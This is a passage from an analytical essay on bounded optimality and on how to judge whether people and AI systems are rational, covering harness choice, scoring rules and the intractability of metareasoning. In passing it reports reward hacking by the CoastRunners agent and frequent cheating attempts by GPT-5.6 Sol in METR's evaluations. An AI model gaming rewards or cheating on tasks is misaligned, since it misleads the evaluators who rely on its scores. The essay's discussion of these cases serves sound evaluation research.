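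H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain can carry out, u is the utility of the resulting decision or judgment, and the cost is the value of what the person could have done with the same time and mental effort. Lieder and Griffiths think that people use good heuristics that evolution, learning and development have already found, rather than solving this equation themselves.

The analysis has five steps:

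1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind might use, with their costs and the benefits of a more accurate answer.
3. Find the algorithm in this class with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are realistic enough.

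The method can show that people fall short of the best strategy. In some experiments, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right. They earn points for correct answers and can start the next trial as soon as they answer. Researchers have calculated how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than this, although psychologists had often concluded that people decide too quickly.

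Critics object mainly to the fifth step. If a researcher can add a limit whenever the predictions fail, the method will eventually make almost any behaviour look optimal. In a commentary published with the article, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev argues that this isn't hard to do for most experimental tasks. For example, people tend to give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states. They may be choosing optimally from a distorted internal representation of the probabilities, or choosing badly from a less distorted one. A model with the right distortion will fit the data in either case.

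This has already happened with errors in judging probabilities, such as the probability that two events both occur. In another commentary, Adam Sanborn and colleagues describe three explanations. People may average the probabilities of the separate events, which works well when their estimates are noisy. They may follow the mathematics of quantum probability, which needs less capacity to represent combinations of events. Or they may imagine a few cases and count, which saves time. Each explanation has a resource-rational justification, but the limits they assume are probably incompatible. Sanborn and colleagues favour the third, but say that researchers must use experiments to choose between them because they can't do so directly from resource rationality.

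Researchers can also adjust the environment. The critics Davis and Marcus gave examples of memory failures that the brain has the capacity to avoid. Lieder and Griffiths agreed, but replied that human memory may be optimal for the environments in which it evolved, where navigation and social life mattered more than memorising ten-digit numbers. This may be true, but without independent evidence about those environments, it plays the same role as the assumption that the deadline always falls at 8 seconds.

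Armstrong and Mindermann had also considered this strategy. They thought resource rationality could in theory redefine many biases as optimal for some set of ancestral environments, which would help observers guess people's planners. But they expected this to be extremely difficult in practice, and they objected that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they consider certainly false.

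### A useful method or a claim about people?

Rahnev's main complaint is that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes treat optimality as a finding when it is an assumption used as a method. Assuming optimality can help a researcher find people's limits even if the assumption is false. Almost everyone sprints 60 metres and jogs 1,000, so people clearly adapt to their limits, and we understand runners better if we measure how quickly their muscles tire. But this doesn't show that anyone jogs at the optimal pace.

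He gives two further reasons why the method can't show that people are rational. Laboratory tasks are among the simplest that people face, so good performance on them is weak evidence of rationality in the rest of life. The full standard also requires a description of every environment that shaped a person's mind, including their ancestors' environments, and nobody could provide one.

In their response, Lieder and Griffiths accept the distinction. They describe bounded optimality as a way to search through the endless possible mechanisms, and agree that a successful model shows the assumption to be useful rather than true. They also say that evidence of irrationality has serious caveats, because poor performance could result from a bad strategy, a tight limit or both. They therefore concede much of the sceptic's case about people, but only to the extent that current methods can't yet settle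 the question, not that it has no answer.

The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks when a departure from the standard counts as an error. People may have to use rough heuristics to choose their heuristics, so we can't expect them to match the standard perfectly, and nobody has said how close they must come. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the standard applies to a mechanism's average performance over all the situations it is adapted to, including the time and effort of choosing between heuristics. A few bad decisions therefore don't show that the mechanism fails to meet the standard. This reply is consistent with bounded optimality, but it means that critics need much more evidence before they can call anyone irrational.

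### Measuring the limits separately

The obvious remedy is to require separate evidence for each limit. Lieder and Griffiths say their method already requires researchers to base each assumed constraint on existing evidence or test it. Rahnev wants new limits tested on independent data, preferably under new conditions. For claims about rationality, he wants researchers to fix every number in the model before fitting the behaviour, and he says very few papers do so.

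Research on children shows how such a test can work. Children younger than about 8 to 12 often combine several sources of information poorly, which may be because they lack the necessary mental mechanism or because they have it but find the tasks too demanding. In a third commentary, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin report that when they simplified the task, children aged 6 and 7 combined what they had learned with what they saw as well as adults did, and in a statistically optimal way. This is strong evidence against a missing mechanism. It doesn't show that the children make the best use of their limited resources on the harder tasks. Showing that would require comparing their strategy with the alternatives.

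An excuse invented to make behaviour look rational may also have consequences elsewhere. Economists often criticise models with imperfectly rational consumers on the grounds that a standard model with fully rational consumers could produce the same behaviour. Spiegler (2011), in *'But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?'*, examines a market model with imperfectly rational consumers and finds that the rational versions tend to carry unwarranted "extra baggage". He concludes that economists should demand more proof from anyone who offers them.

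The excuses for r₃ also have consequences that an evaluator can check. If the machine can't run r₂, it should fail to run r₂ on every other task. If answers below 0.7 are useless, someone choosing between answers of quality 0.5 and 0.2 shouldn't care which they get. Such checks can refute a particular excuse, but they can't rule out every excuse at once. They also can't distinguish between the accounts in the chess table, because the goal of losing material, combined with a planner that picks the worst result for that goal, predicts the same moves as the sensible account in every position.

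### Why start by assuming fewer limits?

Fleig-Goldstein offers a different defence, which concerns the order in which researchers test their models. Fleig-Goldstein's earlier paper, *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (2026), compares the method to research on gravity. Newton worked out what motions different forces would produce, so that astronomers could infer the forces from the motions they saw. Similarly, psychologists use a model of optimal behaviour to predict what people would do without a certain limit, and the gap between the prediction and people's actual behaviour is evidence of what the limit is. The psychologists then add the limit to the model, calculate the new optimum and look for the next gap.

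The paper on topological learning theory argues that this process should begin with few limits because models with fewer limits are easier to refute. Suppose someone's probability judgments have followed Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, in every task so far. They may be ideally rational, or they may have limited memory that the tasks were too easy to strain. One clear failure would refute the hypothesis that they are ideally rational, but they could keep succeeding indefinitely without refuting the claim that some limit exists.

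Fleig-Goldstein illustrates the order with four hypotheses, each of which adds a limit to the one before:

1. The person can't perceive everything relevant and has to infer the rest.
2. They also have finite memory, so they can only approximate the correct inference.
3. They also have limited energy for sampling, which means imagining or recalling cases.
4. They also use too few samples for the energy they have.

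A researcher should keep the first hypothesis until the data rule it out, then move to the second, and so on, just as one might try a straight line before a curve when fitting data. Under some conditions, this method eventually reaches the correct hypothesis and keeps it. A researcher who assumes limited memory too early has no such guarantee. They will be wrong about anyone without that limit if they never give up the assumption, but if they give it up after a long run of successes, they may be abandoning the truth and have to return to it later.

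This is a good reason to test hypotheses in a certain order, but it isn't evidence that people are rational. The guarantee puts no bound on how long the process will take. It also doesn't rank models with different kinds of limit, such as the three explanations of probability errors, because Fleig-Goldstein considers one agent more rational than another only if its limits are a proper subset of the other's. Finally, the method begins with an assumption about the person's goals, so it can't be used to show that the assumption is wrong.

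The fourth hypothesis causes another problem, because someone who uses too few samples for the energy they have seems to be using limited resources poorly, which Lieder and Griffiths would call a departure from resource rationality. Fleig-Goldstein says that the constraint is the set of conditions under which poor performance appears, not the poor performance itself. But if the constraints include misusing one's resources, then saying that every agent is optimal given its constraints no longer contradicts saying that some agents are irrational, and the two sides disagree mostly about words.

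### Too little computation, or a different goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Someone who assumed it was trying to finish would have judged it a very poor racer. But it was doing well by the score it was trained to maximise, and more computing power would not have made it finish the course.

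The difference matters because more computation should help a system that fails for lack of it, but may make a system that pursues a different goal better at the wrong task. Unlike a psychologist, an evaluator of an AI system knows the machine's speed and memory and can restart the system in the same state as often as necessary, so the main unknown is the goal. Even the designers can't infer it from the training reward alone, since the system may have learned to pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training.

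One test is to change the amount of computation. If the chess program with the two positions searches deeper, it will find the knight sacrifice and win more material. On the sensible account, more computation helps it achieve its goal. If its goal were to lose material, more computation would make it worse at achieving it, which is a good reason to reject that account. This test assumes that more computation doesn't make a program worse at achieving its goal. Without that assumption, we could treat the search depth as part of the situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply to the program's behaviour at every depth. The assumption is modest, because the theory of metareasoning shows that an agent whose estimates are right on average never expects to lose from further computation, apart from the time it takes.

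A failure that persists with more computation doesn't prove that the system has a different goal. The program that searches every line to the end of the game would still lose on time at ten times the speed, because its method would still take far too long. A more direct test would give a system the same position as a puzzle, with the same computation budget. If it finds the sacrifice there, lack of computation can't fully explain why it missed the move in a game. The puzzles should include positions with no winning move, because otherwise the system could infer from the puzzle format that there is one to find.

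Repeating a question also helps to separate kinds of error. For numerical answers,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance.

The first term on the right measures systematic error and the second measures scatter. Suppose the correct answer is 0.7. A model that answers 0.5 half the time and 0.9 half the time has an average squared error of 0.04, all of it scatter. A model that always answers 0.5 has the same average squared error, all of it systematic. Averaging many answers would correct the first model's error but not the second's.

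Potash found a similar contrast between GLM 5.3, whose inconsistencies were mostly scatter, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose contradictions tended to persist. The persistence doesn't show that Gemini is pursuing a different goal, because limited computation can also produce the same error repeatedly. A chess program that looks only two moves ahead, for example, misses the same sacrifice every time because its search is too short. Scatter is better evidence against a stable hidden goal, but it isn't conclusive, since some goals reward unpredictability, as in rock, paper, scissors, where a good player chooses at random.

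An evaluator can also measure a system's estimates separately from its choices, as in the contract experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* A model that turns down a profitable contract after giving a low estimate of its chances may have misjudged its ability. If it gave a high estimate, either it doesn't choose by expected payoff or it based its choice on a different estimate from the one it stated. Rahnev's example of distorted probabilities has the same ambiguity, and asking the model for another estimate won't resolve it.

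## Which machine, tasks and utility the verdict assumes

Defenders of the unlimited ideal, defenders of bounded optimality and sceptics disagree first about whether an evaluator can choose the machine, tasks and utility function for the comparison without being arbitrary. Carr complained that nothing tells us which of people's limits to hold fixed. Russell and Subramanian face the same complaint because they propose a "machine-dependent standard of rationality". The unlimited ideal avoids only part of it. The function f_opt doesn't depend on the machine, but it does depend on the tasks and the utility function, which defenders of the ideal still have to choose.

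### Changing one term at a time

In the example with three rules and a random deadline, the program that runs only r₂ has a value of 0.25 on the original machine, and no program does better. If the designer installs a processor that is twice as fast, r₂ finishes after 2.5 seconds, which is before the deadline 75% of the time, so its value rises to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. But r₃ now finishes after 3.5 seconds, which is before the deadline 65% of the time, so its value is 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. The program that runs only r₂ is therefore no longer optimal, even though its value has increased.

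The other two terms matter just as much. The table shows four of the programs, with one change at a time from the original example.

| Change | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₁r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| The machine is twice as fast | 0.18 | 0.375 | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Deadlines fall between 0 and 5 seconds | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Having no answer at the deadline scores −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.19 |

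With the shorter deadlines, r₂ never finishes in time. The penalty breaks the tie between r₁r₂ and r₂, because r₂ fails to give an answer half the time and r₁r₂ only a fifth of the time. Doubling every deadline would have the same effect as doubling the machine's speed, since only the ratio of deadline to running time matters.

However, an evaluator can be wrong about the machine's speed by 10% and still reach the right verdict, because the program r₂ stays optimal on any machine between 0.7 and 1.2 times the original speed. Russell and Subramanian speculate that designs with their weaker, asymptotic form of bounded optimality are stable over a fairly wide range of speeds. They make exceptions for machines so small that a slight change in speed alters the best design, and for machines so powerful that they can compute perfect decisions in time.

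### Four candidates for a language model's machine

Carr's difficulty arises again with language models, even when the evaluator knows the hardware exactly, because the evaluator can draw the line between machine and program in several places. Chips run the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the prompt and tools direct what the weights do.

| Machine | Program | Who could have chosen a better program | What a bad result tells against |
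|---|---|---|---|
| The chips | Everything that runs on them | The developer and the operator together | The whole design |
| The network design before training | The weights | The developer, with different data or methods | The training |
| The trained weights | The prompt, tools and harness | The operator who builds the product | The operator's choices |
| The weights with their prompt and tools | The notes, plans and code that the model writes for itself | The system | The system |

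If the chips are the machine, the standard is very strict. Almost certainly no existing model is the best program a data centre could run, so every model fails, and nobody can tell from the failure which part to fix.

Hüllermeier and colleagues separate the levels for simpler learning software by treating the predictor, the learner that produces it and the tool that selects the learner as different agents. Suppose the predictor can only be a straight line and the true relationship is a curve. Even the best line will be wrong at many points. They compare this line to a bounded optimal program, although the line is limited by expressive power rather than computing time. The learner isn't to blame for the best line's errors, but it may be to blame if it returns a worse line than its data supported. Even when the learner returns the best line, the tool may be to blame for selecting a method that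 only fits lines.

If a model's weights are the machine, the program is whatever surrounds them. *LangProBe* (2025) calls these surrounding programs "language programs" and compares them across several models on quality and cost. The program made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions and are scored by how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model with two surrounding programs, or harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, for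 about $17,000. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

If the weights are the machine, the Standard harness is clearly not the best program for these games, but that is no criticism of Astra. If the machine also includes the harness, the program consists of the notes that Astra writes, and some of the missing 37 points may be Astra's fault. An evaluator could test this by giving the same model better notes in the same harness. A higher score would show that Astra's own notes were poor. If the evaluator also holds the notes fixed, only one program is left, so it is trivially optimal.

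Someone might object that the fault lies with the training, since the weights determine which notes the model writes. Both descriptions can be right. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues point out in *The roots of rationality* that a fixed limit at one level may result from a flexible process at a slower one. For example, infants lose their sensitivity to the sounds of foreign languages during their first year, which suits a child who will hear the same language for years. An adult who can't distinguish two foreign sounds has to treat this as a limit of the machine, but someone studying development can treat it as part of the program and ask whether a different course of development would have been better.

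### Forgetful software

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- On March 26, it tried to save computation by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn.
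- On April 16, it added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made the code worse, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3%.

The API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that the models "were not to blame". This is correct if the machine is the weights, because the same weights did better with a different harness. The users were also correct that the product had become worse.

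Neither fact shows that the model reasoned badly. Because of the bug, it kept working without any record of why it had made its earlier edits. Repeating a check is sensible if its result has been deleted. Bhui and colleagues distinguish irrational behaviour, which could have met the standard but didn't, from "arational" behaviour, to which the standard doesn't apply. The repeated deletion was arational, since no deliberation produced it. Lowering the default effort, however, was a choice, so we can ask whether it was a good one.

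Anthropic both trains the models and builds the product, so the question here is which of its decisions was at fault. When a different company builds the product, the same analysis separates the two companies' responsibilities.

### Training tasks, deployment tasks or one hard prompt

A system may be well adapted to the tasks it trained on but badly adapted to later ones. For instance, children who grow up in hostile homes become more alert to threats, and Bhui and colleagues report that this alertness persists long after they move to a different household. Alertness that is useful in the first home may be a burden in the second.

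OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that evaluations should match the conditions in which people use a model. OpenAI trained its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its previous reasoning, and the model has the same access in OpenAI's products. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 discarded that reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with this harness. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

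This is good evidence about how Sol performs in its usual conditions, but it doesn't show that the official harness was a mistake. ARC Prize wants a common interface so it can compare models from different providers, and it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the settings it recommends, because they are part of its own API.

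A single hard prompt is a poor basis for a verdict, though a tempting one. If the evaluator treats one known prompt as the whole task environment, the best program just prints the stored answer, and any model that reasons before answering is suboptimal.

Testing a model only on hard prompts can also mislead. Suppose a model answers 95% of its users' prompts correctly at any level of effort. On the other 5%, high effort raises its chance of a correct answer from 20% to 80%. If a correct answer is worth 1, high effort gains an average of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 per prompt. If the extra delay lowers utility by 0.05 per prompt, low effort is the better single setting for all prompts. But on a hard prompt, high effort gains 0.6, and the delay still lowers utility by only 0.05. Someone who tests only hard prompts will repeatedly see the model stop too early, and may wrongly conclude that its setting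 is bad for its users.

The conclusion changes if the model can identify hard prompts with little computation. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model determine how much reasoning a task needs. If such a model reasons too briefly about a prompt it could have identified as hard, the mistake may be the model's rather than the operator's.

Leaving rare situations out of the tasks causes the opposite error. Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems its users reported, and the deletion bug affected only sessions left idle for over an hour. A harness with that bug can look fine on tasks that include no such sessions.

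### Who bears the cost of computation

In the three-rule example, thinking is harmful only when it makes the agent miss the deadline, but running the machine also costs money. Suppose that each second costs the provider 0.05. The program r₂ runs for 3.75 seconds on average, because the deadline sometimes interrupts it, so its net value is 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625. The program r₁ runs for 1.8 seconds on average, so its net value is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. A user who pays a flat fee should prefer r₂, but anyone who counts the provider's costs should prefer r₁, so an evaluator who calls r₁ irrational has left those costs out.

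The same conflict arose over Claude Code's default effort. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared to freeze, and users reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic's tests found that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the company made it the default. Users then said they preferred more intelligence by default, and Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, calling the earlier change "the wrong tradeoff". Yet most users who could have changed the medium setting had kept it. Their choices and their complaints therefore suggest different utility functions, unless many of them never noticed the setting. Some users couldn't change it, since Fortune reports that the default was fixed for Pro subscribers to the desktop version.

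Zhang (2026) notes in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* that on a shared machine, starting work early for one user can delay another user's answer. A policy that looks rational for each user separately can therefore be bad for all of them together.

The available budget also determines which policies an evaluator can fairly compare. In Zhang's example, a system receives four blocks of text, one per second. It may learn which question to answer only when the text ends, and it must then answer within half a second. As the text arrives, the system can build a general index that works for any question. This takes 3.25 seconds of processor time, including writing the answer. Or it can guess the question and prepare only for that one, which takes at most 2.75 seconds, but the answer is on time only if the guess is right, which has a probability of 0.6. With a budget of 3.5 seconds, guessing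 is a poor choice because the index always works. With a budget of 2.75 seconds, the index takes too much processor time, and guessing is the best policy on Zhang's list.

In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the utility function belongs to the designer, so using more resources need not have any downside for the system itself. Writing another page of reasoning has no downside for a model unless its training penalised length or the text takes up space it needs later. OpenAI notes that performance can drop slightly as the context window (the text a model can take into account at once) fills up. A model that writes far too much may therefore waste its user's money without doing worse on anything its training rewarded, in which case the criticism applies to the training.

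Even a clear question about cost can have very different answers, depending on what is counted. To compare Astra's costs with people's, ARC Prize calculated that it had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also estimated that the energy a tester's brain used would cost about 0.067 cents per game as electricity. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second. Neither is wrong, but anyone who claims that people solve the games more cheaply than a model has to specify which figure they are using.

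### Systems that change their own program

So far the program has not changed during evaluation. Russell and Subramanian analyse a designer who learns the rules and their qualities from examples. Suppose each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within ε_q of the truth. With high probability, the finished program falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε_q. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen program and underrate the rejected one. This learning happens outside the agent, so we can assess it separately from the resulting program.

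They leave open the case where the agent learns. If its program isn't large enough, there may be no stable best configuration. They suggest the agent would then have to adapt to a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. What it learns may also change the situations it meets later, so the task environment is no longer independent of the program.

One solution is to judge the initial program, including its method of learning, by its total utility over its whole life. The verdict then depends partly on how long that life is. Suppose an agent loses 2 units of utility while it learns a program that yields 0.1 more per task. It breaks even after 20 tasks. If it has only 10 tasks left, learning was a mistake, but if it has 1,000, it gains 98 units overall. An evaluator who looks only at the learning period will see an agent performing badly for no apparent reason.

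Some systems change their program while their machine stays fixed. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) studies code that uses a language model to improve programs, including itself. Its formal analysis fixes the model, the maximum running time and the utility function. If a program may run for 600 seconds and the model takes 20 seconds to respond, the program can call the model at most 30 times. The model also can't write a program longer than its maximum response. Because the model, time limit and utility function stay the same, an evaluator can compare each version of the code with the previous one.

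Astra did something similar in PRO-LONG, an ARC-AGI-3 harness that let it run its own code. ARC Prize reports that in a maze game, Astra began with a navigation program, then added combat rules and a model of moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. The first navigation program was inadequate for the patrols if it alone counts as the agent's program, but if the program is the whole process of writing and revising tools, the revisions are part of what made it good. ARC Prize adds that such results reflect the model and its tools together, and that its human testers had no such tools.

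### Can evaluators choose the verdict they want?

All this lets evaluators make a system look foolish by choosing a harness that discards its reasoning, or excuse any failure by calling its cause part of the machine. Developers have this freedom when they choose the settings for their own announcements, as do critics when they choose which prompts to publish.

The scoring rule alone can change a result greatly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, METR's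 usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. R&D World reports that discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

A standard that ignored resource limits would have the same problem. A perfectly rational agent would also cheat under one scoring rule and not under another, so someone would still have to decide which rule reflects the purpose of the tasks.

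Yet once the evaluator has stated the terms, whether the verdict is true doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. r₂ is optimal with the original machine, deadlines and utility, but not with the faster machine, and these two verdicts don't contradict each other. The two scores for Astra are also compatible. ARC Prize says its two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", and it labels each result with the harness that produced it.

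Score comparisons can mislead when people drop the harness labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, spread a comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement, but about 40% of the reported difference came from the change of harness.

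Even when an evaluator states the terms, they may not be sensible, and a true verdict about an irrelevant machine can mislead people. Committing to the terms before seeing the results helps. Zhang recommends that researchers register the deadline, the resource limits and the main measure of success in advance. Evaluators can also vary the terms and report where the verdict changes, as with the range of speeds over which r₂ stays optimal. If a conclusion holds for every plausible machine and cost, it is hard to dismiss as a product of the evaluator's choices.

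The purpose of the verdict narrows the choice further. Someone buying a programming agent should hold the finished product fixed and use tasks like their own. A company that builds such agents should hold the weights fixed and vary the harness, while a laboratory deciding how to train its next model should vary the weights. They will often reach different verdicts on the same failure, because they can change different things.

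### What a complete verdict states

To say that a system falls short of bounded optimality, an evaluator should state:

- the machine, including its speed and memory, and which parts of the system belong to it
- the alternative programs, and who could have chosen them
- the tasks, how often each occurs, and when deadlines and information arrive
- the utility function, including whose costs it counts and how it scores rule-breaking
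- the period that counts, if the system learns
- the size of the shortfall, and the better program if anyone has found one.

For example, the machine could be Astra's weights at maximum effort, the programs could be harnesses, and the tasks could be ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, with action efficiency as the utility. The Standard harness is then not optimal, because the Provider Adapter harness scores 98.6%, about 36 points more. This shortfall doesn't count against Astra, because whoever selects the harness could have chosen the better one. The Provider Adapter harness may not be optimal either, since another harness might score higher.

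## Whether optimality can be computed or checked

Even after choosing a machine, a set of tasks and a utility function, an evaluator may be unable to find the best program or recognise it. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) argues that bounded optimality avoids arbitrary choices about how well an agent has to do, but "seemingly at the cost of applicability", because someone would have to find the best algorithm for the available resources. It cites Shlomo Zilberstein, who claimed in 2008 that bounded optimality had produced very few successes and was less promising in practice than other approaches to limited agents.

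### Too many programs to test

The number of programs that fit in the chess computer's 8 megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits. If a tester had tried a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang, the number tested would have 36 digits.

The best program can be easy to find even when there are many candidates. The simulated mail sorter had 40 networks, which can form 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) sequences, counting only those in increasing order of quality. Russell and Subramanian find the best sequence in roughly n²L steps, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. For the mail sorter, that is 40² × 820, or about 1.3 million steps. Their method builds long sequences from the best shorter ones, so it doesn't have to test most of the possible sequences.

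This shortcut works less well when the running times are very precise, because measuring them in nanoseconds instead of seconds makes L a billion times larger. Russell and Subramanian also report a result by John Binder about methods that can only look up the probability that the deadline has arrived by a given time. In the worst case, the number of look-ups these methods need grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Rounding the running times avoids this. For these simple programs, it lets the designer get as close to the best program as they like in a reasonable time, even where exact optimality is hard to achieve. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult when the programs are more varied.

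### Deciding exactly when to think

An agent could instead try to meet the standard for deliberation exactly, by working out the value of every step of thinking. Lin and colleagues analyse this problem for an agent trying to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, such as a Mars rover planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. At each moment, the agent either takes the action its current plan specifies or waits while its planner carries out one more instruction. The right choice depends on both the state of the world and how far the planner has got, so the metalevel problem has a state for every combination of the two. A grid of 100 by 100 cells and a planner that runs for a million instructions give 10 billion combinations.

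Lin and colleagues prove that solving the metalevel problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. If the planner needs T steps, metareasoning might need something like T² or T³, but not 2ᵀ. Although this doesn't show that metareasoning is intractable, they still call exact metareasoning "utterly impractical" because it takes appreciably longer than solving the original problem. The agent then has to decide how to divide its time between the two, which is another metareasoning problem, so the regress starts again. Their method for setting up the metalevel problem also runs the planner to the end, to record every stage it passes through. By then, the agent no longer needs to know whether planning was worthwhile. If the agent can't predict how its planner will progress, it has to learn this from experience, which makes the problem even harder.

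Their practical alternative uses how much the last round of thinking improved the plan to predict how much the next round will. On a simulated windy grid, it beat every simpler rule they tried, even when they chose the best settings for those rules. It gained little on a grid where the wind usually blew the agent away from its goal while the agent was thinking. Looking several rounds ahead is better in theory than looking one round ahead, but it performed poorly in their experiments because the prediction errors accumulated.

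### Leaving the hard work to evolution or a designer

Lieder and Griffiths avoid the regress for people by suggesting that evolution has already found good heuristics. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, reply that this only moves the difficulty to evolution. The problem they say evolution would have to solve includes a list of situations, a set of possible actions, and a score from 0 to 1 for each action in each situation. It also includes a class of decision procedures, each with a cost. The task is to find a procedure whose average score reaches some minimum and whose cost stays below some limit.

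They prove that this problem is NP-hard for resource-rational procedures. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no method can reliably solve every case in a reasonable time. The proof translates a problem already known to be hard into this one, so a quick solution to this problem would also give a quick solution to the known hard one. Their formulation allows the minimum score to be far below the best possible, so settling for "good enough" doesn't remove the difficulty. They also argue that the randomness of evolution can't overcome the limits on efficient computation.

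Rich and colleagues also prove that a classically rational procedure is easy to find, because a short program can examine every combination of actions and situations and pick the best action. A chess program that searches to the end of the game is similarly easy to write but far too slow to use. A designer who wants a program that is both fast and good faces the same problem as evolution.

Some cognitive scientists answer that people only behave as if they were doing the optimal calculation, so its difficulty doesn't matter. Wright and van Rooij examine five interpretations of this claim in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* and conclude that none avoids the problem. On the most literal interpretation, people's behaviour matches the optimal answer in every situation, so whatever produces that behaviour would be solving the hard problem.

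These results concern the worst case, and the tasks that people and machines face may be easier. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes work by Camara on choices among many combinations of options. If such a choice separates into parts that don't affect one another, deciding each part separately can make the problem manageable. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way like this, but say that this isn't yet an explanation. Someone who claims that a system is near-optimal because its tasks are easy should therefore identify the structure that makes them easy. Appealing to approximation isn't enough, since most forms of approximate Bayesian inference are as intractable as exact inference when the inputs are unrestricted.

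### Limits on what more thinking can add

An agent may not need the exact value of a computation if it knows upper and lower limits on that value. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, derive such limits for Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plans by simulating what might follow each action. They cite Lin's paper as showing that exact values are intractable, which is a stronger claim than its theorems establish. They also cite a more relevant result by Madani and colleagues, who show that finding the best way to divide a fixed number of computations among the options is intractable even in a simple bandit problem.

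Sezener and Dayan give the example of two rooms, one with two boxes of money and the other with five. You choose a room and then take one box. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold €0 or €100. If you have to pick a box blindly, either room is worth €50. If you can look into every box first, the room with two boxes is worth €75, because there is a three in four chance that at least one box holds €100, and the room with five is worth about €97.

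The static value is the value with no further information, and the dynamic value is the value with complete information. Sezener and Dayan prove that if the agent has decided which computations to do next, an action's expected value lies between the two. For example, looking into two of the five boxes makes that room worth €87.50.

Suppose you could have €80 for certain instead. The room with two boxes is then never worth choosing, because it is worth at most €75 however many boxes you can look into. You can't tell from the limits whether to choose the room with five boxes. It is worth €75 if you can look into one box and €87.50 if you can look into two, so you need to know how much computation will be available.

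At each step, Sezener and Dayan's programs choose the computation expected to most increase the static or dynamic value of the best action. Sezener and Dayan prove that the programs find the best action if they can compute forever, and report results competitive with leading methods. Neither finding shows that the programs make the best use of a finite amount of computation. The programs also stop only when no computation has any value, so a designer who cares about time has to add a penalty for it.

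Another approach is to learn how to combine such limits. *Learning to select computations* mixes a one-step estimate of a computation's benefit, which can be too low, with the value of perfect information, which can be too high, using weights learned from simulated decisions. In the earlier example with two computations, the one-step benefit of the first was 0 and the value of perfect information was 0.0125. Equal weights give 0.00625, which is more than the cost of 0.005, so the agent starts computing. With the same weights, it continues after good news and stops after bad news, which is the best plan. But weights learned for one kind of task may be wrong for another.

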